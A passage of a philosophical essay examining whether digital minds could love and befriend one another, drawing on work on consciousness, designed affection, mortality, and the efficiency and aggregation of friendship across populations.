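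The replacement argument is therefore safer if premise 2 covers only conscious minds, but it is hard to know which minds are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that consciousness does not depend on our particular biology, but they disagree with each other about whether it could exist in computer chips. Behaviour may not settle the matter either. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner that includes asking a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical self, and they note that advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training prevented this. Robots that had learned to imitate particular people's affections would be especially hard to assess.

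A mistake about this would do harm beyond reducing total well-being. In a second post, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, Helton argues that attempting friendship with a language model thwarts a person's use of one of her most valuable capacities, even if it relieves her loneliness. A conscious digital mind whose companions were all unconscious would be in the same position, and might never find out.

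### Love potions and love by design

Suppose digital minds are conscious and care about each other, but only because someone designed them to. It is natural to doubt that their love is their own if their maker decided whom they would love.

Love potions are the usual example of designed affection. A man slips one into a colleague's drink. She was in love with someone else, but now she is devoted to him, however badly he treats her. Few people would say that this love is really hers. Haji and Cuypers, in *Love Imperiled*, discuss a related case from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists secretly implant values, desires and beliefs in someone. Pereboom holds that she is not free or morally responsible when she acts on them, because she is not the ultimate source of what she does.

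But nobody seems to be the ultimate source of her own love. *Love and Free Will* argues that love would largely survive the discovery that we have no free will, because we do not choose whom we love and do not want to. The paper still holds that love can be more or less authentic, and examines love potions and an imagined love drug, Lovezac, to work out the difference. Ron (2025), in *Love Potions and Love Letters*, argues that even love of God does not require libertarian free will, the power to make choices that earlier causes do not determine. If these arguments are right, the potion must be objectionable for some reason other than giving love an outside cause.

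Three features of the potion could explain the problem: it overrides what the woman already cared about, it works by deceit, and it makes her love insensitive to how the man behaves. These features can occur separately. Suppose a maker builds two digital minds, Ines and Otto, to love each other from their first moment. They have no earlier attachments for the love to override, neither has tricked the other, and both can know exactly how their love began. Their case resembles the potion only if their love doesn't depend on how the other behaves, so that Ines would adore Otto even if he tormented her.

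Parents influence whom their children love, too. They encourage a boy to play with his sister and are pleased when he grows fond of her, and nobody thinks this makes his affection false. But upbringing works through the child's own experience, and he can come to reject it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the contrast between upbringing and design when they ask whether people may engineer digital minds to respect human interests. They acknowledge the worry that it is wrong in itself to control a child's inclinations in detail by methods that bypass the child's own mind and will.

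They note two differences in the digital case. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers may have no default and must give a mind some preferences. An engineered child might also grow up guilty or frustrated because deeper inclinations conflict with the engineered ones, whereas a designer might be able to give a digital mind a more unified character. The first point is convincing. The second is less reassuring about love, because inner conflict is sometimes how people discover that a relationship is bad for them. If a maker removed every inclination that could conflict with Ines's love, she would be at peace, but she would find it harder to notice that Otto was mistreating her.

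Parental love is an even closer parallel. Natural selection favoured parents who became strongly attached to their own children, because the children carried their genes. A mother does not usually choose this attachment, and it has a definite target, yet her love is a standard example of genuine love. Natural selection has no intentions, whereas Ines's maker does. The maker's intentions help to decide whether the maker has wronged someone, but such intentions do not explain what is wrong with the love caused by the potion. If the woman had instead eaten a wild berry with the same effect, nobody would have manipulated her, and her devotion would seem no more her own.

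### Equal moral status does not make a friendship real

Shulman and Bostrom endorse the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which might seem to answer the objection from design. Under this principle, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence differently. A being has moral status if its interests matter in their own right. If Ines functioned just as a human woman does and had the same experiences, her pain would matter as much as the woman's.

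Showing that digital minds were our moral equals would not show that they were friends with each other. Moral status belongs to an individual, while whether a friendship is genuine depends on how two individuals relate to each other. A rich widow and the con man who marries her for her money both have full moral status, but he does not love her. Most people think a dog has lower moral status than a human, yet many of them would call their dog a friend.

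The principle also applies only to beings that function in the same way. If Ines would go on loving Otto whatever he did, and the human woman would leave a man who tormented her, then they function differently. But suppose that Ines and the woman would respond alike in every situation. An objector who still thinks that only the woman's love is genuine has to explain why origin matters so much here, when it does not discredit a mother's love. Hurka's account offers a partial answer, since Ines and Otto have no shared history when they first wake, and false memories would not give them one. But they could acquire one by living together.

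### Responding to reasons and being free to leave

A better test than origin is whether love responds to reasons, meaning that it would change if the considerations supporting it changed. Love responds mainly to the good of the person loved and need not follow their merit. Parents go on loving a cruel son, and someone who drops a friend on meeting a wittier person was not much of a friend. A mother who gives her son money will stop, out of love, when she learns that he spends it on heroin. If a maker had fixed Ines's kind acts along with her feelings, she would keep giving Otto money even if it harmed him.

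The test also explains what is wrong with flattery. Klara's task is to stay close to a child, please her and help her. Anyone with that task will eventually have to choose between pleasing and helping, and a friend will sometimes choose to help. A companion that always chooses to please is not responding to the other's good, whether a company trained it that way or a designer built the same trait into a whole population.

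Freedom to leave is a separate test. Ines might see that she should end the relationship but be unable to, because her feelings will not change or because her maker would delete her if she tried. Lott and Hasselberger say that friends voluntarily affirm their friendship, and Ines's affirmation would mean little if she could not withhold it. The test is less suitable for family love, since a baby cannot leave its mother, and a mother's love for her baby is not more genuine because she could leave.

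Neither test requires anyone to leave. A couple can be happy together for sixty years, and love each other genuinely, without ever having a reason to part. A maker could therefore give Ines and Otto compatible characters, introduce them as a matchmaker would, and let them decide what to do. If they came to love each other, the objection from design would not show that their love was false. The objection therefore does not defeat Premise 2, provided that digital minds are conscious and their makers give them this freedom.

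The maker would have to give up any guarantee of success. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça want humanity's successors to start with the best human dispositions but have some freedom in how they behave, so that they can cope with a changing environment. They accept that nobody could then predict how the successors would treat each other. Some of Ines and Otto's neighbours would drift apart, and others would never like each other. Friendships that nobody could end would have the weakest claim to be real, yet a maker who wanted as many lasting friendships as possible would be tempted to make affection permanent.

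## Whether love needs vulnerability and death

Ines and Otto might be free to leave each other and still not love as humans do. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital lives without disease or ageing and much less pain than ours. Some philosophers think love depends on these weaknesses, because people love as beings who need each other and will die. If they are right, premise 2 is false even for conscious minds whose makers leave them free.

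Discussions of this challenge often treat four properties as one. A being is mortal if it will die. It is dependent if it needs others in order to live or do well. It is open to loss if someone it cares about could die, leave or change. Its time and attention are limited if giving more to one person means giving less to another. Because humans have all four, it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another. But a man can lose his wife without anyone dying, if she leaves him, and an octopus is mortal even though it spends most of its life without needing another octopus.

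### Why immortals might love less

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether people wish their friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods. A friend who became a god would be too far above them to remain a friend, so they would be wishing to lose him. Aristotle answers that people wish a friend well for his own sake, as the sort of being he is, so they wish him the greatest goods a human being can have. Perhaps they do not wish him even all of those, since each man wishes good to himself most of all.

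Inequality ends the friendship in this example. Aristotle thinks kings, who are mortal, are also too far above most people to be their friends. The passage gives people a reason not to want their friends turned into super-beneficiaries, but it doesn't rule out friendship between two gods, or between two digital minds with similar powers.

Martha Nussbaum's essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990) starts from the *Odyssey*. In Burton's retelling, *Odysseus, Calypso, and the Philosophy of Immortality*, the goddess Calypso loves Odysseus and offers him eternal life and youth, but he goes home to his mortal wife, Penelope. Nussbaum thinks readers want him to refuse because the life Calypso offers has no shape. Its pleasures would continue endlessly without risk, sacrifice, grief or children. In *The Therapy of Desire* she adds that if children could survive without parents, human relationships would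 take on the "optional, playful character" that Homer gives to the gods.

Calypso is an awkward example for this view. She cannot die and does not need Odysseus to live, yet she loves him. When she loses him because the other gods order her to let him go, she complains bitterly that they begrudge goddesses their mortal lovers. Her love may be possessive, since she has kept him on her island for seven years, but it is hardly playful.

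Bernard Williams argues in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that endless life would become unbearable. Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, has taken an elixir that has kept her at 42 for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. Williams thought this was more than a personal quirk. In his view, people have reason to go on living because they have categorical desires, such as the desire to bring up a child or finish a book. These are desires that do not depend on assuming one will be alive anyway. If Elina's character stays fixed, she will eventually exhaust everything that could satisfy such desires. If it keeps changing, it is unclear why she should care now about the life of the woman she will become. Couples would face the same dilemma, since after ten thousand years two people might have nothing left to say to each other or have become strangers.

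Samuel Scheffler's Tanner Lectures, published as *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), are best known for imagining that humanity ends soon after one's own death, but the last lecture, *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, is about personal mortality. Scheffler thinks it is reasonable to fear death, but also that people could not stay confident in the value of what they do if they never died. One reason is that valuing things involves choosing between them in a limited time. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this with John Rawls's idea that questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce. For Scheffler, people can likewise value things only if time is moderately scarce.

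Martin Hägglund argues in *This Life* (2019) that people can care only about what they might lose, and that the risk of losing someone is part of why that person matters. He concludes that "an endless life is just as meaningless as a timeless one" (quoted in Church Life Journal's *Hägglund's Defense of Faust*). According to Spirituality & Health's *Book Review This Life* (2019), he also stresses that people depend on others, whom nobody can master or control.

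### Needing others and letting them in

Care ethics, a school of moral philosophy centred on giving and receiving care, treats dependence as a basic fact of life. Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) argues that theories of justice designed for independent equals overlook this dependence. Everyone begins life needing total care, and many people need it again through illness, disability or old age. Somebody has to provide that care, and a good deal of human love grows out of the work.

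Digital minds could exist without needing one another's care in infancy or old age. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a new digital mind can be a copy of a fully formed one, whereas nine months of human pregnancy produce "a drooling baby". A population that was adult from the start would have no infants to bring up and no frail parents to nurse. It could still have friendship and romance, but it would lack a parent's love for a small child unless its makers gave new minds a childhood. Its members would still depend on hardware and electricity, but that dependence would not lead to love, just as people do not come to love their power company.

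Friendship between adults requires less vulnerability. Aristotle argues that even a happy and self-sufficient person needs friends, because nobody would choose to have the whole world on condition of being alone. Happy people want to do good to others, and they enjoy sharing discussion and thought. Only the wish to do good requires that the friend lack something, and she can lack something, such as an honest opinion of her poem, without being fragile.

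David Velleman's "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999) argues that love is an awareness of another person's value that makes the lover drop her emotional defences against him, so that he can hurt her. Rival theories also imply that love makes people vulnerable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), Harry Frankfurt identifies love with caring about someone for his own sake, which leaves the lover vulnerable to what happens to him. Robert Nozick holds that lovers want to form a "we" and pool their well-being, so that harm to one is harm to both. Some philosophers who see love as concern for another person, such as Alan Soble, keep the lovers' identities more separate.

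A mind that nothing could hurt would have no defences to drop, but that alone doesn't show that it couldn't love. A two-year-old loves her mother before she has learned to guard herself against anyone. Her mother can still make her cry, though, and it would be much harder to describe a mind as loving its companion if it stayed equally content whatever he did or whatever happened to him.

### From human love to digital minds

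The case against digital love is most persuasive if it leaves out dependence, which at most shows that one kind of love would be missing, and relies on loss and limited time:

A. Human lovers are open to losing each other, and they give each other part of a limited life.

B. A being that could not die would face no real loss and no real limit on its time.

C. What human love requires in these respects, all love requires.

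D. Digital minds would not die.

E. So digital minds could not love.

Velleman, Frankfurt and Nozick all support A's claim about loss, and the claim about limited lives is plainly true of humans. The argument's first problem is its assumption that only death can take a friend away.

### Losing a friend who cannot die

Fischer (1999) replies in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire* that immortals would still have a great deal to lose. A marriage could fail, and the pain of separation could last indefinitely. An immortal might hope for a reconciliation or a happier marriage later, but would also risk many more failures. Parents would still have to protect their children from physical and psychological damage, even if the children were certain to survive. Courage would still be possible, because people could face disfigurement or separation from those they love.

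Williams's dilemma supports Fischer here. If immortals' characters change over the centuries, a woman may find that nothing she loved in her oldest friend is left, although he is alive and well. Immortals would have far more time than we do to lose each other this way. Hägglund's argument from loss therefore doesn't justify his conclusion about endless life, because an endless life, unlike a timeless existence, could be full of quarrels and departures.

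A defender of B could say that death is different because it is final, while estranged immortals might one day reconcile. But a friend who has changed completely may never change back. And a mother whose grown son has cut her off does not love him less because they might reconcile.

### Whether scarcity makes love valuable or only urgent

Limited time might still matter to love, even if immortals can lose each other. In *Love and Death*, Werner (2015) rejects the claim that mortality explains why we love at all, because an immortal with a body would still be lonely, feel lust, and want somebody to know and value her. But he has some sympathy with the claim that mortality explains why we love so deeply, because people who know they cannot keep each other forever are less likely to take each other for granted. Todd May goes further in an interview that The Dish reposted in *Love In The Time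 Of Immortality* (2013). He thinks relationships between immortals would be shallower, since urgency is part of loving someone.

Love can become more urgent without becoming more valuable. A couple who learn that one of them has a year to live may treat each other more tenderly, but this does not mean their love was worth less before. If scarcity alone made love valuable, the love of a couple with ten years left would be worth more than that of an otherwise identical couple with fifty. Scheffler avoids this absurd result because he claims only that valuing requires some limit, not that a tighter limit is always better.

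An immortal's attention could still be limited. If she spends this evening with one friend, she cannot spend it with another, and if she misses her son's first concert, he will never have another. Fischer similarly argues that immortality would not remove difficulty. Philosophers with unlimited time to write would still find it hard to get papers into the leading journals, and they would face an unlimited number of rejections. Choosing between people could likewise still involve loss, although an immortal would have more chances to make up for a bad choice.

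Boredom is a more serious threat to very long relationships. Werner is sympathetic to Williams and suspects that immortals would need a constant succession of new partners. He also cites surveys in which most adults report having fallen in love only a few times, mainly when young, and suggests that the odds of falling in love might keep declining. In a 1994 reply to Williams, Fischer distinguished pleasures that people exhaust after one experience from pleasures they can repeat, such as music or sex, if they leave enough time in between. Talking to an old friend seems to be a repeatable pleasure.

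Engineers might also remove boredom, which Shulman and Bostrom list among the mechanisms that restrict human enjoyment. Williams would have objected, since he thought boredom could be a correct perception that one's life had become empty. His worry has some force in love, because a mind that could never tire of anything would be as fascinated by trivia about a stranger as by its wife's conversation. A better design would reduce the boredom that comes from mere repetition but leave the mind able to notice when a relationship had become empty.

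### Whether all love must be like human love

Scheffler's argument may show that immortals could not live a human life. In John Danaher's reconstruction, which appeared on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the conclusion is roughly that an existence that lost much of what is central to our idea of human life might not count as human. But the replacement argument does not include the claim that digital minds would live human lives. The loss would affect premise 2 only if it removed love itself.

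Some of what humans value in love would certainly be lost. Werner quotes James Lenman's description of human relationships as "travelling companionship" through life's stages, including old age and death. Digital minds that did not age could not grow old together. But two people who fall in love at 25 and part at 30 don't grow old together either, and they may still have loved each other.

The Christian idea of *agape*, God's love for people regardless of their merits, is a more extreme case. Most Christians believe that God cannot die and needs nothing, so anyone who believes that such a God loves us must reject C. An atheist can still accept that the idea makes sense. But the example is less useful for friendship, because Aristotle thought God was too distant to be anyone's friend. Some Christians would also say that God made himself vulnerable by becoming human.

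Werner thinks bodies explain more about love than death does. He cannot see how two disembodied souls could meet, communicate or share experiences, and he argues that we love people's characters as their bodies express them. This would be a problem for a digital mind running alone with no senses. But two minds in a shared simulation could have faces, voices and places to meet, which would resolve most of his doubts.

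### Grief and engineered happiness

Love does seem to require any being to care about its friend's troubles, and on Hurka's account this includes being sorry when they happen. That conflicts with the painless digital lives Shulman and Bostrom describe.

Loss does not require pain. Fischer imagines that someone's daughter dies while trekking in the Himalayas, and that the parent, at home, dies of a heart attack five minutes later, before hearing the news. He thinks the daughter's death harmed the parent during those five minutes. By the same reasoning, a mind that could not feel pain could still lose a friend. But it would not grieve, so it is natural to doubt that it had ever cared about the friend.

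Research on bereavement complicates this doubt. Moller's *Love and Death* (2007) draws on evidence that many people show little distress after a partner's death, and that this reflects ordinary resilience rather than the disorder researchers had tended to suspect. Moller argues that resilience is troubling mainly because it leaves people unable to appreciate the significance of what they have lost. Smuts replies in *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience* that it dismays us for the simpler reason that we will no longer care about the person who died.

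Smuts's explanation is more helpful to a designer, because it separates caring from suffering. If Ines died, Otto's love would look shallow if he stopped caring about her within the hour, but it would seem intact if he went on missing her and wished for the rest of his life that she had lived, even if he could sleep and work. Engineers could therefore make grief less crippling without making love false, but they could not remove sorrow altogether. Keeping some sorrow might reduce happiness only slightly, since engineers could still remove toothache, cancer and hunger, which contribute nothing essential to friendship.

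### Short lives and deletion

The argument against immortal love also assumes that digital minds would not die. Shulman and Bostrom think that if people treated digital minds as they now treat software, there could be "extremely large numbers of short lives and deaths", even relative to the size of the population. Owners would have an economic reason to erase obsolete minds, because they could immediately use the hardware to run copies of the newest, more productive edition. The erased minds would be psychologically mature but only recently created, and could have lived for a long time if someone had paid to keep them running.

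Unless backup copies change what deletion means, these minds would be mortal, dependent and constantly exposed to loss. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such minds would have an especially strong claim to resources for longer lives, because dying young greatly deprives a being that could live long, and seems unfair when others live long. If death is also bad in itself, apart from the life it prevents, rapid turnover would make things worse by causing more deaths for each year lived.

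Such a population would have too little time for friendship. Aristotle thought that close friendship needs time and familiarity, and quoted a proverb that people cannot know each other until they have "eaten salt together". Fast hardware would help, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would live through about 19 years in a week, long enough to make a close friend. But an owner who deleted minds to save money might not pay for that speed, and a mind that ran at human speed and lasted three days would barely have time to meet its neighbours. Scheffler's condition was a moderate scarcity of time, and such a life would be much too short to meet it.

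### Making minds fragile on purpose

If minds without a natural lifespan could not love, a maker could give them one. But the maker would need a reason for doing so that parents do not need for having mortal children. Few of us think parents wrong their children by bringing them into existence knowing that they will die, but parents cannot choose to have an immortal child, whereas the maker could let the mind live on.

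More intense love would be a poor reason to make a mind fragile. A doctor who withheld a cure from a dying woman to make her last months with her husband more tender would do her a terrible wrong, even if the months were more tender. The cases differ because the woman already exists, whereas a maker might be choosing between a fragile mind and a different, sturdier one. But Shiller's climate example suggests that this difference does not excuse the maker. If the sturdier mind could love nearly as well, choosing the fragile one would add an early death for only slightly better love.

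Fischer's and Werner's replies make it unlikely that only fragile minds can love. If only fragile minds could, the comparison with parents would be much closer, and a short life with love in it might well be worth giving. Love does seem to need a narrower kind of vulnerability, in that a friend must be able to disappoint, change and leave, and his suffering must be able to cause sorrow. A maker who gives minds real freedom and concern for each other makes them vulnerable in these ways without adding disease or a date of deletion.

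If digital minds found that endless time made them careless of one another, they could choose to limit their lifespans. Elina Makropulos had a similar choice, because each dose of the elixir lasted three hundred years, and she eventually refused another.

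## Whether digital minds could have more friendship

Premise 3 says that digital minds could have more friendship, love and community than humans from the same resources. In two sentences, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship could be "boiled down to its basic constituents", such as loyalty, an understanding of each other's characters and interests, and a history together. A designer could then put these back together as efficiently as possible. Digital minds might then have more friends than humans do, and their friendships might be deeper and last much longer.

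Digital minds' speed and low cost of living might increase the total amount of friendship. But an advantage that needs proportionally more hardware does not support premise 3.

### Number, depth and length

According to *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (Dunbar, 2025), people have on average about five close friends, within a wider circle of about 150 friends and relatives. The 906 adults surveyed in *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied widely in how they said they divided their energy between closer and more distant relationships.

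Dunbar thinks time and mental capacity both limit the number of friends a person can have. The closest friendships need contact about once a week, and keeping track of what other people think and want takes a good deal of brainpower. Social media might have relaxed the first limit by making contact quicker. Dunbar tested this with two British surveys in *Do online social media cut through the constraints that limit the size…* (2016), and found that people had about as many friends on Facebook as other people have offline. He concluded that mental capacity is a limit in its own right. Engineers could presumably raise that limit, and a digital mind might remember a million acquaintances in detail, but it would still need time to keep in touch with them.

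Understanding may be the easiest part of friendship to speed up. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Aron, Melinat and colleagues had pairs of people spend 45 minutes on tasks that involved telling each other about themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fast Tracking Intimacy* reports that more than a third of the student pairs talked or spent time together afterwards. The researchers thought the closeness felt much like the ordinary kind, but doubted that it brought loyalty or commitment. Digital minds could go further by opening their memories to each other, which would let them know each other very well within hours but might not make them loyal.

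A longer life would not by itself give a digital mind more friendship than a human has at any one time. Dunbar reports that people replace about one of their five closest companions every ten years. A mind that lived for a thousand years and changed friends at the same rate would have about 105 close friends in all, but never more than five at once. It could, however, keep a few friends for centuries, and those friendships might be deeper than any human one.

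### Speed and the cost of living

The University of Kansas's *How to make friends?* (2018) describes research by Jeffrey Hall, who studies communication, on how long it takes to become friends. Hall asked 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months about someone they had met since moving. He also asked 112 new students about two people they had just met, and asked again four and seven weeks later. He estimated that it takes 40 to 60 hours together to form a casual friendship, 80 to 100 to become friends, and more than 200 to become close friends. Hours at work counted for less than hours spent hanging out. The figures are rough, partly because people who like each other choose to spend more time together, so closeness causes some of the hours.

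If humans need about two hundred hours together to become close friends, two digital minds that ran a thousand times faster could become close friends in about 12 minutes.

This is much quicker but no cheaper. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, then more steeply near the limits of technology. Running two minds for 12 minutes at a thousand times human speed would therefore take at least as much computing as running them for 200 hours at human speed. Speed would also make it hard to stay friends with anyone slower. If a human paused for one second before answering, the fast mind would experience a wait of almost 17 minutes.

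Digital minds could have more friendship mainly because they could live on less energy. If the energy for one month of human life could sustain 120 months of digital life, as Shulman and Bostrom imagine, and digital minds spent the same share of their time with friends as humans do, the same energy would support 120 times as many hours of friendship. Digital minds might spend a larger share of their time with friends, since they would not have to sleep, cook or travel to see each other.

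David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive, beyond alluding to falling hardware prices. He adds that a huge digital population would not be evidence of efficiency, because it might use a huge amount of resources. One participant in *Futures with Digital Minds* suggested assuming that digital minds will start out about as energy-efficient as humans at producing consciousness, and then improve. On that assumption, most of the early saving would come from not needing bodies, houses and cars.

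### Whether a faster life contains more well-being

Philosophers disagree about whether a life goes better if it contains more experienced time per calendar year. Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024) mentions the dispute in a footnote and cites Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), which argues that experienced time does not matter in itself.

Many people find the opposite view obvious because of cases like this one. Tiny probes record all activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recording to run two simulations of her, one lasting less than an hour and the other lasting decades. Suppose each simulation is a conscious person with exactly Simone's experiences. The two lives feel the same from the inside, so it seems neither can contain more pleasure or pain than the other.

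Mogensen replies that we can't say whether two lives feel the same until we decide which moments to compare. If we match moments by the clock, the two lives differ almost throughout. If we match them by experienced time, we assume what the case was supposed to prove. If we allow any matching, we can pair each moment of a constant one-second pain with the moment twice as far into a constant two-second pain. The two pains would then count as feeling the same, though the longer one is surely worse.

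Mogensen also argues that experienced duration looks unimportant when we consider what it might be. One theory is that time seems to slow down when people's thoughts speed up relative to events around them, as many people report from car crashes. But a pain is no worse just because the sufferer thinks faster while it lasts. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a minute seems longer when it contains more of them. He objects that a mind could instead have continuous experience. An eight-hour pain would obviously be worse for that mind than a one-second pain, but we could not measure how bad either was by counting frames.

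Mogensen concentrates on pain and expects the argument to extend to pleasure, but it is less clear that it extends to friendship. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to the common argument that we should measure time subjectively because we measure happiness that way. It objects that this argument seems irrelevant to any theory of well-being except hedonism. For an objective list theorist, the value of a friendship plausibly depends more on what happens in it than on how long it lasts, whether in experienced time or clock time. If two minds share as many jokes, confidences and favours in 12 minutes as two humans do in 200 hours, their friendship seems to lack nothing that the human one has.

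Counting only clock time, rather than the time a mind experiences, would do little to help the case against replacing humanity. A designer could run digital minds very slowly, using very little computing, and an hour of their pleasure would count as much as an hour of ours. At a thousandth of human speed, two of these minds would need about 23 years to experience 200 hours together. Few people would call that an efficient way to produce friendship, which is a reason to doubt that clock time is the right measure.

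### Attention, exclusive love and one more friend

Fast digital minds, like immortals, would still have to choose which friend to spend an hour with, even if what they experienced as an hour took less than four seconds by the clock.

Suppose a close friendship takes five hours a week. A human with 25 free hours can keep up five. A digital mind that never slept or worked would have 168 hours, enough for 33. Having nearly seven times as many close friends is a real advantage, but 33 is far fewer than thousands. Friends can also meet in groups, though people tend not to confide in a group of twenty. A larger mind might hold a hundred conversations at once, but it would need more hardware. A mind that sent duplicates of itself to see different friends would also need more hardware, and it would be unclear which of them was the friend.

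More friends are not always better for humans. Dunbar cites a study of about 38,000 Europeans over 50, which found that people with about five friends were the least likely to develop symptoms of depression over the next two years. He thinks people with more friends did worse because they had too little time for each. If he is right, the best number of friends would be higher for a mind with more time.

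Even with unlimited time, each new friend might add less than the last. The first friend ends a person's loneliness, but by the fiftieth she probably has most of what friends can give her. Mathers also worries that a mind that maximised one good might have very little of the others, when a good life may need a balance. Friendship itself could suffer, because people who did nothing but see their friends would have little to tell them.

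A mind cannot get more of some kinds of love by having more partners. Many people want to be their partner's only partner, and value the relationship partly because it is exclusive. A mind with a thousand spouses might love them all, but none of them would have an exclusive relationship with it. Other people don't want exclusivity, or think the wish for it is just jealousy. But if exclusivity does add value, a population of a million can contain at most 500,000 exclusive couples, however capable its members are.

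Friendships grow with population in much the same way. A million minds form about 500 billion possible pairs, but if each mind has time for 33 close friends, there will be only 16.5 million close friendships. Doubling the population would double that number. A great increase in digital friendship would therefore have to come mostly from having more minds. Whether so many friendships would make the world better is a question for premise 4.

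### Ten years lived and ten years remembered

A designer could try to skip the 200 hours. Shulman and Bostrom list past interaction as part of friendship but do not explain how anyone would supply it. One way would be to give new minds memories of interactions that never happened.

Mara and Paul are digital minds who have been friends for ten years. They have quarrelled and made up, and when Mara could not pay for her computing, Paul slowed himself down for a month so she could keep running. Vera and Sam woke for the first time this morning. Their maker gave them detailed, matching memories of ten years of similar friendship, including a month when Sam slowed himself down for Vera. Neither pair can tell by introspection whether their memories are true.

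Vera and Sam do understand each other if their memories suit their characters, because each correctly expects the other to be generous. They may also be loyal from now on. But Vera is grateful for a sacrifice that nobody made, and she will see her mistake if she learns the truth. They also lack the shared history that, on Hurka's account, gives a friend's good extra weight. Mogensen gives a similar example about pain. One minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes is clearly not as bad as six minutes of pain. Likewise, false memories of ten good years do not add ten years to a friendship that has lasted one morning.

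A history can also survive without the memory of it. If an accident destroyed Paul's memories of Mara, it would still be true that he had slowed himself down for her, and she would still have reason to be grateful.

A hedonist can reply that false memories are harmless as long as nobody finds out, but hedonism only requires Vera and Sam to be happy, whether or not they are friends.

It is also unclear how much the maker would save by creating false memories. To make them convincing, the maker might simulate the ten years in such detail that Vera and Sam actually experienced them. Their history would then be real, and the maker would have saved nothing. If nobody experienced those years, the maker saves work only because the friendship never took place. A maker who wanted to save time could let two minds live through ten years at a thousand times human speed, which would take less than four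 days.

### Taking friendship apart

Rebuilding friendship from its constituents also requires a complete list of them. A butler and his employer may be loyal to each other, understand each other perfectly and have interacted for thirty years, and still not be friends. Shulman and Bostrom offer these three constituents only as examples, so they can add others. The University of Kansas's *Friendship Relationships* cites the communication scholar William Rawlins, who describes friendship as voluntary, personal, equal, mutual and affectionate. The butler and his employer are not equals, and they may not be fond of each other.

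A longer list of friendship's constituents would still leave out how they are connected. Ruth is loyal to Ben partly because of what they have been through together, and she understands him because she was there. If a maker installed her loyalty and her understanding separately, she might have as much of each, but neither would have come from the friendship. This matters less for understanding, which can be just as good however she came by it, than for a shared history, which she can have only by living through it with Ben.

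The idea of efficient friendship also treats time together as a burden. Dunbar describes friendships as demanding to maintain, and for busy people they are. But friends also enjoy each other's company during those hours, and Lott and Hasselberger count sharing part of one's life as a condition of friendship. If minds were designed to become close friends after one hour and then rarely meet, each could have far more friends but would spend very little of its life with any of them.

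Premise 3 is therefore plausible in a modest form. If digital minds need far fewer resources than humans, the same resources could support many more of them, each with more time for friends, and their friendships could be as real as ours if they lived through them. The stronger claim, that friendship itself could be made far more efficient, is much less plausible, because most of the gain in efficiency would come from leaving out things that make friendship good.

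### Forecasts of how many digital minds there will be

The 67 experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* in early 2025 gave a median probability of 20% that digital minds would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. The survey then asked them to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast how fast digital minds' total capacity for well-being would grow. The median forecast was that this capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten. A few participants expected much slower growth, which raised the mean forecasts to about 89 and 498 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

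These forecasts are speculative, and the survey's organisers, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The survey also counted only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for well-being, a standard that would be hard to meet if well-being includes love and friendship, as participants suggested it might.

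Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, forecasts how many individual digital minds there will be. He counts AI systems that display enough of a set of traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. In one method, he estimates how many people will adopt each type of product, from virtual friends to robots. In the other, he projects the growth of computing power and estimates how many minds a small share of it could run. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

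In Shiller's median forecast, most of these minds are consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. He assumes a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week, because it would have no obvious reason to run when its user was not talking to it. At that rate it would take almost eight months to spend 200 hours with its user, and it would have no time left to make friends with other digital minds. There could therefore be billions of digital minds by 2050 with hardly any friendships between them.

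## Adding up friendship across populations

Even if digital minds can have real friendships, and the same resources can support more of them, the replacement argument still depends on premise 4, the claim that a world with more friendship, love and community is better. This premise assumes that we can add up these goods across different lives. Adding seems less natural for friendships, which matter mainly to the people in them, than for wheat or electricity.

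### How philosophers compare populations

In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main theories of what makes one population better than another. On the total view, the better world is the one with the greater sum of well-being. This implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any world of excellent lives, there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. On the average view, the better world is the one with the higher average well-being. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but implies that adding many people with good but below-average lives can be worse than adding a few miserable people.

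Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. They can model this by adding up the square root of each person's well-being, so that raising one person from 0 to 1 counts as much as raising another from 1 to 4. Critical-level theorists subtract a fixed amount for each life, so a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds that amount. Person-affecting theorists agree with Jan Narveson that morality is about making people happy rather than creating additional happy people.

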